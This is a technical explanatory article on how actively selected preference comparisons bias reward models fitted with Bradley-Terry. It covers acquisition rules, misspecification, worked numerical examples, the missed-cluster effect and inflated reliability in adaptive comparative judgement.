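# Sampling bias from actively selected preference data

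## What active selection of preference data is, and what it distorts

AI developers often train systems using a numerical model of human preferences. To build this model, they show a human judge two options, such as two answers to the same request, and record which one the judge prefers. Judges are slow and expensive, so many developers let an algorithm choose the pairs, on the theory that some judgements improve the model much more than others. This is active selection, which applies active learning (machine learning in which the learner chooses its own training examples) to preference data. The chosen pairs are unusual by design, so a model fitted to them can be wrong about the ordinary cases it is used on. The mismatch between the labelled pairs and those ordinary cases is called sampling bias.

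### Comparisons and the reward model

One question of the form "which of these two is better?" is a comparison, or query. A reward model gives each option a score, and developers fit it so that the scores predict which option people prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

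P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 out of 100 judges should choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every option changes none of these probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter.

Fitting means searching for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the average loss, where the loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Developers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people find relative judgements easier and make them more reliably (Zhao and Jun, 2026, *Towards Optimality in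 Active Preference Learning*).

### Why developers choose, and what they choose from

The cost of a human preference label depends heavily on the task. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about $1.30 to $1.55, dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples it collected. In the same paper, an example that one language model wrote and another labelled cost between one and two cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each human-labelled pair, with each judgement taking between ten seconds and five minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. Medical or legal comparisons may each need a specialist.

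Unlabelled comparisons cost almost nothing, since a language model can write as many candidate answers as anyone wants. Developers therefore start with a large pool and a budget to label only a small part of it. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes the standard loop. The current model scores the pool with an acquisition rule, judges label the comparisons with the best scores, and the developers add the new labels to the training set and refit the model. The cycle repeats until the budget is spent.

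Active selection can greatly reduce the amount of annotation needed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report results comparable to or better than those of fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data, although a large language model, rather than people, did the labelling. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random sampling in one common training set-up.

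Developers ultimately care about the deployment distribution, rather than the pool or the labelled set. The deployment distribution is the mix of cases on which the reward model, or a system trained on it, will be used.

### The usual acquisition rules

Uncertainty sampling picks the comparisons whose outcomes the current model predicts with the least confidence. Under Bradley-Terry, these are the ones with a predicted probability nearest to one half. Committee disagreement fits several reward models to the same labels and picks the comparisons on which their predictions differ most. Melikidze and colleagues use a related rule, training a set of small networks on top of one frozen language model and treating the spread of their scores as uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies a disagreement rule to pairs of trajectories in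 control tasks.

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should, on average, reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. A committee of two models shows how this differs from uncertainty sampling. If both members give a comparison a probability of 0.5, the outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but the expected gain is zero because either answer leaves both members equally credible. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, their average is still 0.5, but either answer will make one member much less credible, and the expected gain is 0.37 on the natural-log scale.

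Optimal design, the oldest approach, comes from the statistics of experiment planning. It represents each comparison by x, the difference between its two options' features, and uses the Fisher information, the sum of x xᵀ p(1 − p) over labelled comparisons, where p is the predicted probability. This matrix grows when the comparisons cover many directions of difference and when their outcomes are uncertain, since p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at an even split to about 0.05 at p = 0.95. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible parameters. A G-optimal design minimises the worst prediction variance over the pool. When the posterior (the probability distribution over parameters given the labels) is Gaussian, maximising expected information gain amounts to D-optimality, as Shen and colleagues point out.

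These rules do not all favour the same comparisons. Zhao and Jun object to D- and G-optimal design because both consider only how wide the model's uncertainty is. If the range of plausible score differences is wide but entirely above zero, the winner is already clear, whereas a narrow range that includes zero leaves the winner uncertain. By contrast, Melikidze and colleagues get good results from two rules of their own that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Which cases an actively selected dataset has too many of therefore depends on the rule.

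### What an unrepresentative sample distorts

In an invented example, a pool of 1,000 comparisons matches deployment exactly, and a crude reward model scores each answer as w times its length in hundreds of words. In 900 of the comparisons, all from open-ended questions, one answer is 200 words longer than the other, and judges choose the longer one 88% of the time. In the other 100, from yes-or-no questions, the answers differ by 100 words, and judges choose the longer one only 27% of the time. No single w fits both groups, so the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can match people's preferences. The w that best fits the whole pool is about 0.89.

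Suppose a developer can pay for 100 labels and uses uncertainty sampling, starting from a rough model with a positive w. The model's predictions are closer to one half when the difference in length is smaller, so all 100 labels go to yes-or-no questions.

Active selection biases the estimate of average loss upward even if the model is not refitted. With w held at 0.89, the model's expected loss is 0.43 over the pool but 0.99 over the 100 chosen comparisons. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, found an error in the same direction when they scored a fixed network for recognising handwritten digits on actively chosen images. The average was too high because the rule had picked the hardest images. The error was small on a second set of images, which showed clothing.

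Refitting the reward model on only the 100 labelled comparisons moves w to about −1, so the model now scores the shorter answer higher everywhere, including on the open-ended questions that make up nine-tenths of its work. Its average loss over the pool rises to 1.76, but its loss on the 100 labelled comparisons is a respectable 0.58, so the problem is not visible in the training data.

The reported confidence is also misleading. The Fisher information from those labels is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 19.7, which gives w a standard error of 0.23 and a 95% interval from roughly −1.4 to −0.6. The value that would serve the pool best, 0.89, lies far outside this interval. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The interval measures how precisely the chosen comparisons determine w, assuming the model has the right form, and doesn't account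 for the comparisons that nobody labelled. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) describes the extreme case: with a sufficiently flexible model, a learner can gain an infinite amount of information and still learn nothing useful about the region of interest if no training point lies near it.

Real reward models use far more than length, and the sign reversal above depends on this model being so crude. The example also shows that one distortion can occur without the others. If judges' choices had followed w = 1 on every question, 100 near-ties would have given a fair estimate of w with a valid interval, but the average loss on those near-ties would still have been 0.58, compared with 0.39 for the pool.

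### Two meanings of "active learning bias"

The literature uses one phrase for two of these problems. Farquhar and colleagues start from the population risk, the average loss of a model over the whole distribution of interest. Since nobody has labels for all of that, researchers substitute the average over the M labelled points,

(1/M) × (loss on point 1 + … + loss on point M).

This average is correct in expectation when points are chosen at random, but generally not when they are actively chosen. Farquhar and colleagues call the discrepancy active learning bias. It is a property of the estimate, and it exists even for a fixed model that was never trained on the points. It also affects training, because developers fit a model by minimising the same average and so optimise the wrong objective.

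Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, take over the phrase and define it by the result of training. They compare the expected loss of the model fitted to adaptively chosen data with that of the best model in its class, both on the target distribution:

(loss of the adaptively trained model / loss of the best-fitting model) − 1.

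In the invented case, the bias as Farquhar and colleagues define it is an overestimate of 0.56 (0.99 − 0.43). As Sloman and colleagues define it, the bias is 1.76 / 0.43 − 1, or about 3.1, so the trained model's loss is about four times as high as it needed to be. Zero on this second measure would mean that active selection did no lasting harm. When the model class does contain the truth, the first measure can be large while the second tends to zero as labels accumulate.

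*Sampling bias* is the difference between the mix of labelled comparisons and the deployment distribution. It can cause both a *biased loss estimate*, which is an error in the measured average loss of a given model, and *excess loss*, which is the harm that remains after training, measured on the deployment distribution.

### When the pool differs from deployment

Much of the theory assumes that the pool is a fair sample of the target distribution. *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (2022) explicitly assumes that the pool and the test cases both come from the target distribution, and that only the small initial training set may come from elsewhere. If this holds, a labelled sample that matches the pool also matches the data the model will be used on.

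The assumption is often doubtful for preference data. Melikidze and colleagues generate their candidate answers with 30 open-weight language models from 12 families, whereas a reward model used in training may have to score the output of a single model that keeps changing. Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic conversations begin with requests that a language model wrote while playing randomly assigned personas, and real users may well make different requests.

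The pool and the cases of use can also differ only in the proportions of the groups they contain, a mismatch that *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) studies. If yes-or-no questions make up 10% of the pool above but 40% of what users send, the best w falls from 0.89 to about 0.57, but even a random sample of the pool still gives 0.89. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* has a more extreme example from biology, where the goal might be to predict the structure of complex human proteins while the pool holds simpler ones that are easier to crystallise.

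Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, use separate symbols for a reference distribution of comparisons, the distribution that active selection produces, and the prompts on which they evaluate the result. This notation is worth copying because the differences between these distributions need different corrections. Importance weights (multipliers that offset how often the selection rule chose each comparison) can correct the difference between the labelled sample and the pool, but not the difference between the pool and deployment. Where the second difference is large, Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be much larger than the first.

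Some researchers have hoped that active selection would make up for an unrepresentative pool, and Farquhar and colleagues found at least two papers motivated by this hope. They argue that active selection does this only if the chosen points resemble the population more closely than the pool does. There is no reason to expect that from an acquisition rule built to find informative cases.

### How the problem came to notice

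The problem is about as old as modern active learning. David MacKay noted the bias from selective sampling in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992), though he argued that a Bayesian may ignore it. Sanjoy Dasgupta and Daniel Hsu raised it again in *Hierarchical sampling for active learning* (2008). Most of the correction methods that followed are for settings where examples arrive one at a time and the learner immediately decides whether to ask for a label.

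Most applied work ignored the bias from active selection. Farquhar and colleagues informally surveyed the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that used neural networks and built on a 2017 study of active learning for images. Only two mentioned that selection biases the loss estimate, and none did anything about it. The sample is small and covers deep learning rather than preference data, so it is evidence of common practice in a neighbouring field.

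Recent preference work differs in how it handles the shift that selection causes. Zhao and Jun weight every selected comparison equally when fitting their model, which is defensible under their assumption that some setting of the parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. Du and colleagues cite Farquhar and colleagues on this shift and build their selection rule around one of its consequences.

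## Judging whether the chosen comparisons will bias the reward model

An unrepresentative set of comparisons does lasting harm mainly when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches people's preferences everywhere. Fitting such a model leaves errors on some comparisons to reduce errors on others, and the remaining errors tend to fall on the kinds of comparison that the sample contains least often. If some setting does match everywhere, it fits the oversampled comparisons as well as the rest, so training will find it from any sufficiently varied sample, given enough labels. Small samples can still bias even a correctly specified model.

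### What the fit converges to

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the usual procedure for fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the average KL divergence between people's true choice probabilities and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The average weights each pair of options by how often it appears in the data. If the model can match the true probabilities, the average can reach zero under any weighting, so changing the weights doesn't change the fitted probabilities. This holds only for pairs that appear in the data. If the model can't match the true probabilities, the fitted ones depend on the weights, which an acquisition rule changes.

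Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how much an unrepresentative sample costs in labels. When the model is correct, they proved, ordinary maximum likelihood is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Its excess loss after n labels is of the order of

trace(I_deployment × I_sample⁻¹) / n,

where the two matrices are the Fisher information under the deployment distribution and under the labelled sample. The formula gives "sufficiently varied" a definite meaning. If the labelled comparisons never vary in some direction that matters in deployment, I_sample has no inverse and the bound no longer applies.

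Ge and colleagues proved that when the model is wrong, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters however much data it receives. Maximum likelihood with importance weights that match the sample to deployment still converges to the best parameters. Their paper and Pukdee and colleagues' both assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Adaptive selection breaks that assumption because each choice depends on earlier answers, so the theorems are a guide to its long-run behaviour rather than a proof.

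### One parameter for length

A simpler version of the length example shows the size of the effect. Every comparison pairs a longer answer with a shorter one, and the reward model uses only which answer is longer, adding w to that answer's score. Under Bradley-Terry, w is then the log-odds that the longer answer wins, and fitting the model means matching the longer answer's win rate among the labelled comparisons. In deployment, 90% of comparisons come from open-ended questions, where the longer answer wins 70% of the time, and 10% come from yes-or-no questions, where it wins 30% of the time.

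In representative data, the longer answer has a win rate of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66, so w = ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66. If a selector draws half its labels from each type, the win rate is 0.50 and w = 0. The fitted model then gives length no weight, although always picking the longer answer would agree with judges on 66% of deployed comparisons. The model's average loss in deployment is 0.693, which is 8% higher than the 0.641 it would have with representative data.

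With 400 labels, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, and the reported 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. The correct win rate, 0.66, is more than six standard errors above the estimate of 0.5. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of yes-or-no questions lowers the fitted win rate by 0.04, so the model favours the shorter answer once these questions make up more than half of the labels. Reweighting the labels to match the deployment mix would restore 0.66, because the sample contains both types of question.

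A model with a separate parameter for each type recovers 0.70 and 0.30 from either sample, because each parameter depends only on labels of its own type. The selected sample gives a more precise estimate for the rarer type, because it contains 200 yes-or-no labels where a random sample of 400 would contain about 40. The interval around 0.30 shrinks from 0.16–0.44 to 0.24–0.36. The trace in Ge and colleagues' formula is 2 for both samples, so average loss in deployment is about the same. If a quarter of the labels came from yes-or-no questions, the trace would fall to 1.6, and a fifth fewer labels would give the same loss. If only a hundredth came from open-ended questions, the trace would rise to about 90. When the model is correct, more labels eventually make up for a poor mix of comparisons.

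### A straight line fitted to a curve

Sloman and colleagues tested this account by simulation, choosing each observation to maximise expected information gain. In the simplest set-up, the true relation between x and y was a quadratic curve plus noise with a standard deviation of 100, and the learner had to predict y for values of x spread evenly from 0 to 100. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 observations each. When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, adaptive sampling reduced the loss faster than random sampling, but both ended at the same loss. When it fitted a straight line, adaptive sampling did worse than random.

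They then measured how wrong each model was, using the average KL divergence, over the target distribution, between the truth and the best-fitting model. In the length example, this is 0.030 for the one-parameter model and zero for the two-parameter one. Excess loss from adaptive sampling rose with this measure, both for lines fitted to quadratics and for quadratics fitted to cubics.

The link can't be due to worse models choosing worse questions here, although the researchers had expected that explanation. In linear regression with known noise, the most informative next x depends on the form of the model, the prior and the assumed noise, but not on any y observed so far. Within each set-up, learners with badly wrong models therefore asked the same questions as learners with slightly wrong ones. Such a learner also never adjusts its questions when the answers contradict its model. The harm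 came from combining an uneven sample with a wrong model, and Sloman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they restricted the range of x in other ways. A skewed set of comparisons that nobody selected actively would carry the same risk.

### Simulated choices among gambles

The same paper contains an experiment on preferences. Sloman and colleagues generated 200 gambles at random. Each offered a gain G with probability p and a loss L otherwise, and a simulated person chose between the gamble and no change. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, in a version with a single unknown α:

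value of gamble = p G^α − (1 − p)(−L)^α.

The probability of accepting was the logistic function of ε times this value, where ε sets how closely choices follow values. The learner asked 100 questions in each of 1,000 simulations, and its loss was measured on all 200 gambles.

When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, both kinds of sampling came close to the lowest achievable loss, and adaptive sampling got there faster. In other simulations, people followed cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed as a better description of how people choose. The theory distorts probabilities and multiplies losses by an extra factor, here between 1 and 2. The researchers chose parameters that no value of α could reproduce. Adaptive sampling then gave a systematically higher loss than random sampling. Excess loss again tended to rise with misspecification,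 but less strongly than for the curves.

This study is the closest published analogue to a misspecified reward model, with paired options, a logistic choice rule and a standard information-based acquisition rule. Its setup is much simpler than real reward modeling, since the learner had a single parameter and the judges were computer programs. The result shows that the problem can occur in preference learning, but not how large it is for a reward model built on a language model.

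In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated moral decisions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. In some simulations the person decided by a shallow decision tree while the learner fitted a linear model. In others the person combined features in ways the learner's model left out, or used different features altogether. When the mismatch was large, active selection usually performed about as well as random questions, rather than clearly worse. When the learner's model could approximately represent the person's preferences, active selection could still do better than random questions.

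### Assuming noisier choices

Sloman and colleagues found that a learner can reduce the excess loss by assuming more noise. When they raised the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 in their regression experiments, adaptive sampling ended with almost the same loss as random sampling. The assumed noise affects both which questions the rule picks and how much weight the learner gives the answers. To separate the two effects, they repeated the experiment with the questions chosen under the original assumption. The improvement was nearly identical, so almost all of it came from giving the answers less weight.

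In the gambles experiment, lowering the assumed ε from 1 to 0.1 while the simulated people kept ε = 1 also reduced the excess loss. This change lowers the predicted acceptance rate for a gamble worth 2 from 88% to 55%. In a third experiment, which fitted a straight-line classifier to curved data, assuming more noise reduced the excess loss but did not eliminate it. Assuming more noise also means the learner learns less from each answer, which loses some of the savings that motivated active selection.

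The remedy doesn't transfer directly to most reward models because their scores usually have no fixed scale. In the gambles experiment, α fixes the scale of the values, so ε has its own effect. But if a developer multiplies score differences by 0.1 in the length example, the fit makes w ten times larger and every predicted probability stays the same. Assumed noise changes the result only if a prior or a penalty on large scores limits w.

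### Later work on design with a wrong model

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, build this caution into both the choice of questions and the update. They replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function and choose questions according to the resulting beliefs. In the simplest version, they raise the likelihood of each answer to a power ω below one, so that each label counts as only a fraction of a label. They tested this version with ω = 0.6 on a preference task in which a simulated agent chose between pairs of baskets over ten rounds. Its prediction error was low whether the model was correct, the data contained outliers or the learner's assumptions about noise were wrong. In a drug-concentration task with ω = 0.2, their approach did worse than ordinary Bayesian design when the model was correct, because it learned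 too slowly. It often did better when the model was wrong, provided that they also used a loss function designed for outliers. With discounting alone, performance got worse as data accumulated.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of discounting from a game. An experimenter chooses questions, then an opponent distorts the process that generates the answers, staying within a fixed KL divergence from the assumed model. The best response to the worst distortion is to raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and as α approaches 0, the information the experimenter expects to gain from any question approaches zero. The experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data, and the theory does not determine its value.

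In the length example, discounting corrects some of the overconfidence but none of the bias. With an ordinary fit and a flat prior, the selected sample gives a win rate of 0.50 whatever the power. Counting each of the 400 labels as a tenth of a label widens the interval to 0.35–0.65, which still just excludes 0.66. A developer would have to count them as about 35 labels to include it, and collecting more labels at the same discount would soon exclude it again. Barlas and colleagues tested outliers and wrong noise distributions, which are problems with the answers rather than with a reward model that is missing a parameter.

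Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) address missing structure more directly in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. They split the squared prediction error on the target distribution into three parts, which can be illustrated with predicted win rates in the length example. The best one-parameter model predicts 0.66 everywhere. Its average squared error, 0.0144, is the misspecification bias, which no choice of data can reduce. The model fitted to the selected sample predicts 0.50, and the squared distance between the two predictions, 0.0256, is the estimation bias. The third part, error amplification, measures whether the two errors are in the same direction. It is zero here because the best model's errors cancel out over the deployment mix, so the total is 0.04. In nonlinear models it can be positive or negative, so a sample can make the misspecification worse or partly offset it.

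Tang and colleagues' bound on the total error multiplies the square of the worst misspecification by the largest ratio of a case's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the sample, so each factor makes the other more damaging. They then designed an acquisition rule, R-IDeA, that favours questions which are informative, keep the sample close to the target distribution and are likely to offset the model's errors. When the model was wrong, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three of their tests: a line fitted to a curve, locating the source of a signal, and a drug-concentration model. In the last two, its sample was also the furthest from the target distribution. An unrepresentative sample is therefore not always bad, even when the model is wrong. None of the tests involved preferences, and Tang and colleagues say they have yet to establish how tight their bound is.

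### Checks before collecting

Sloman and colleagues recommend testing for misspecification before relying on adaptive design, and point to a test that the econometrician Halbert White published in 1982. It compares two estimates of the Fisher information, one from the curvature of the loss and the other from the spread of its gradients, which should agree if the model is correct. This test would miss the problem in the length example. The model's only input is which answer is longer, so the outcomes look exactly like tosses of a coin with a 0.66 chance of heads, and the two estimates agree perfectly. The misspecification shows up only when someone splits the comparisons by question type. In a random pilot of 100 comparisons, about 90 would be open-ended and 10 yes-or-no. The expected difference in win rates is 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.15, which is usually enough to notice. A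 developer should therefore split the pilot by every attribute that might change what people want, including attributes that the model does not use.

Another test checks whether the Bradley-Terry rule holds. Under that rule log-odds add, so if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three, and the fitted scores will depend on how often each pair appears in the data. The test requires many judgements of the same few pairs, which uses part of the labelling budget.

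A more flexible reward model reduces the danger, but only for some kinds of error. In a simulated robot-tuning task, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared a linear reward model with a Gaussian process, which can fit smooth functions of many shapes. Under the same active querying rule, the linear model stalled at more than 10% preference error while the Gaussian process kept improving. Ge and colleagues argue that very large models are so expressive that developers can treat them as approximately correct. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the selection bias helped in linear regression, where each point affects the fit everywhere, but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks, where points mostly have local effects. But a larger scoring network can't fix a violation of the Bradley-Terry rule, because the log-odds the rule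 predicts add up whatever function produces the scores. Flexible models also extrapolate less well, so they depend more on having labels from every region where they will be used.

The developer can check how much the acquisition rule concentrates its queries without collecting more labels. They can run the rule on the pool with the pilot model, sort the comparisons it picks by type, and divide each type's share of deployment by its share of the picks. The largest result is the ratio in Tang and colleagues' bound. It is 1.8 for the half-and-half selector, 90 for a selector that draws a hundredth of its labels from open-ended questions, and infinite for one that never picks them. For comparisons that don't fall into clear types, Tang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many smooth functions over the two samples and is close to zero when the mixes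 match. Given the results for R-IDeA, a high figure is a reason to check more carefully for misspecification, but it doesn't prove bias.

Under Bradley-Terry, later picks depend on the answers, so such a dry run covers only the first batch. For the rest, a developer can copy the design of the gambles experiment: fit a richer model to the pilot data, use it to simulate the judges' answers, and compare active with random selection on those answers, using the reward model planned for the real run. If active selection ends with the higher loss, the reward model needs more parameters or the selection rule needs to spread its queries more widely. The simulation can reveal only those departures from the reward model that the richer model can represent.

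## Finding what uncertainty-based selection never asked about

Importance weights and extra labels can correct an unbalanced sample only if it contains some of every kind of comparison. Uncertainty sampling can leave out a whole kind, because it measures uncertainty with the same model whose gaps it is meant to find.

### How a region drops out

In another invented example, 200 of the 10,000 comparisons in a pool are about medicine doses. Judges tend to prefer the longer answer on most questions, but on dose questions they pick the shorter one 80% of the time because they want the number without long warnings. The reward model is flexible enough to learn this exception if it has labels for it.

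The developer starts with 20 random comparisons. The chance that none of them concerns doses is 0.98^20, or about 67%. In that case the model is fitted only to ordinary questions, and it adds 0.9 points per extra hundred words on every question. The two answers to each dose question differ by 400 words, so the model gives the longer one a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−3.6), or 0.97. Uncertainty sampling therefore gives the highest rank to ordinary questions whose answers are about equally long. Their labels make the 0.9 estimate more precise but barely change the dose predictions, so the next ranking is much the same. If the pool has enough of these uncertain comparisons to use up the budget, nobody labels a dose question.

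The model's average loss on dose questions is 2.9, whereas correct probabilities would give 0.50. Reweighting can't reveal this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their weighted estimates of average loss are unbiased only if every unlabelled item has some chance of being selected. Rules that always take the top-ranked comparison give every other comparison no chance. The estimate then omits whatever the never-selected items contribute to the average, which here is 0.02 × 2.9, or about 0.06. The shortfall is small because dose questions are rare, but a chatbot trained on this reward model would still learn to pad every dose answer.

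Labelling more random comparisons at the start reduces the risk slowly. The developer needs 149 random labels for a 95% chance of drawing at least one dose question, since 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. The number required is roughly 3 divided by the region's share of the pool, so finding a region that holds 0.1% takes about 3,000. The 149 labels would include only three dose questions on average. If the pool had twenty separate regions of 2% each, they would miss one on average.

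### Why a committee can agree and be wrong

Selecting by committee disagreement can miss the same questions, even though it doesn't depend on closeness to one half, because the members have all been fitted to the same labels. Suppose three members value a hundred words at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 points. On a dose question with a 400-word gap, they predict 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. On an ordinary question with a 200-word gap, they predict 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88, which is more than twice the spread. A rule that picks the widest spread in probability therefore also passes over the dose questions, where all three members are wrong.

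Training each ensemble member on a different resample of the labels doesn't help, since a resample can't contain a dose question that the original labels lacked. Different random starting points make neural networks extrapolate differently, but not necessarily on dose questions. The small networks that Melikidze and colleagues train share one frozen language model. If that model represented dose questions much like any others, all the small networks would have trouble telling them apart.

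The result changes if the rule uses the spread of scores instead of probabilities. The members' estimates of the score difference range from 3.2 to 4.0 for the 400-word gap, twice as wide a range as for the 200-word gap. A rule based on scores would therefore select dose questions, along with any ordinary questions with equally long gaps. Labelling an apparently clear case would expose the mistake here, despite Zhao and Jun's objection to such rules.

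Pure uncertainty sampling could also find the region if the model carried a separate doubt about it. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use a standard approximation for the predicted probability:

P ≈ logistic(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)),

where μ is the expected score difference and σ is its standard deviation. If the only doubt is about the value of a hundred words, with a standard error of 0.1, then σ is 0.4 for a 400-word gap and the prediction stays at 0.97. Now suppose the model has a separate length parameter for dose questions, with a prior standard deviation of 1 point per hundred words. Then σ is 4 and the prediction falls to 0.79. That moves dose questions up the list, though not to the top. It also requires the developer to have thought of dose questions in advance, and a developer who had done so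 could simply label a few.

### Missed clusters and rare classes

Hinrich Schütze, Emre Velipasaoglu and Jan Pedersen described this as the missed cluster effect in *Performance Thresholding in Practical Text Classification* (2006), which dealt with sorting documents by topic. A topic can consist of several clusters of quite different documents, and a classifier that starts with examples from only some clusters may confidently reject the rest. Uncertainty-based selection then never picks documents from the missing clusters for labeling.

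Dasgupta and Hsu illustrated the effect in 2008 with groups of points on a line, and showed that a learner can settle on the wrong answer no matter how many labels it collects. Their example is easy to adapt to preferences. Every comparison in the following pool pairs a brief answer with a detailed one, and the model can choose only a threshold on the request's complexity. It predicts that the brief answer wins below the threshold and the detailed one wins above it.

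| Complexity of request | Share of pool | Answer that judges prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 45% | brief |
| 2–3 | 7% | detailed |
| 5–6 | 3% | brief |
| 9–10 | 45% | detailed |

The best threshold is between 1 and 2, where the model gets only the 3% group wrong. Ten random starting labels have a 48% chance of including none from the 7% group. In that case, the learner has labels mostly from the two large groups and puts its threshold about halfway between them, near 5. The comparisons nearest the threshold are in the 5–6 group, where judges prefer the brief answer, so the threshold moves right to about 7.5, halfway between 6 and 9. It stays there because the nearest unlabelled comparisons are then in the groups on either side, and the model gets the 7% group wrong. The learner would have to label 48% of the pool before it reached that group.

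Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost discussed a related problem with rare classes in *Inactive Learning?* (2011). If a class is very rare, the starting labels include few or no examples of it, and the model's uncertainty is little help in finding more. They suggested asking people to search for examples of the rare class instead of waiting for an algorithm to propose them. In preference data, the rare class might be well-written answers that contain one dangerous instruction, which judges would always reject. If one comparison in a thousand includes such an answer, 20 randomly chosen comparisons have a 98% chance of including none.

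### Spending the budget on outliers

Uncertainty sampling can also fail in the opposite way, by repeatedly selecting comparisons that don't improve the model. A model may predict a probability near one half because it lacks data or because judges are evenly split. Suppose 300 pairs in a pool differ only in trivial wording and judges choose between them at random. The model correctly predicts 0.5 for each, so uncertainty sampling ranks them first, and the developer pays for 300 labels that leave the model no better.

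Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues found something similar in *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), which tested active learning on questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of selection methods failed to beat random sampling. The methods favoured groups of questions that the models could not learn, such as those that required reading text in an image or outside knowledge. Active selection did better when the researchers removed many of these questions from the pool. Which questions are unlearnable depends on the model, and some of these would no longer be outliers for current models, which can read text in images.

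Expected information gain avoids coin-toss pairs because it is zero when every committee member predicts 0.5. It helps less when the members keep disagreeing because none of them can represent the pattern. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, choosing the pair with the least predictable outcome recovered the ranking of items best when judge noise was low to moderate. At the highest noise levels, a rule that estimated how well each answer would separate the items produced better rankings.

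### Inflated reliability in adaptive comparative judgement

Education researchers have studied a different consequence of never asking certain questions. In comparative judgement, an examiner picks the better of two pupils' scripts, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns many of these choices into a score for each script. The adaptive version pairs scripts whose current scores are close. Every script still appears in every round, but examiners rarely compare a very good script with a very poor one.

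*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a large early trial. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design and technology portfolios, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs. For four rounds the software matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins. It then looked for pairs about 0.67 points apart, where the better portfolio should win two times out of three. The reported reliability was 0.95, very high for a school examination.

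The figure is the scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality:

(variance of estimated scores − mean squared error) / variance of estimated scores.

In the trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of about 0.67. Both numbers came from the fitted model, as did the overconfident interval in the length example. Anything that spreads the scores out without a matching rise in the estimated errors therefore increases the reported reliability.

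Adaptive pairing stretches the scores. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain that when two strong scripts of similar quality are compared, one has to win, and its score rises sharply because it has beaten a strong opponent. With enough comparisons the effect would average out, but most assessments have few judgements per script. Such errors can also build up along the scale. Suppose scripts at each level beat those one level below with true odds of 1.5 to 1, but the estimated odds are 2 to 1. Over ten levels, the estimated odds of a top script beating a bottom one become about 1,000 to 1, when the true odds are about 58 to 1. A few direct comparisons between top and bottom scripts would correct this, but adaptive pairing avoids them because the winner looks obvious.

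Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to challenge the reported reliabilities. Bramley and Wheadon report in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability coefficient, and that even random data can produce values above 0.8.

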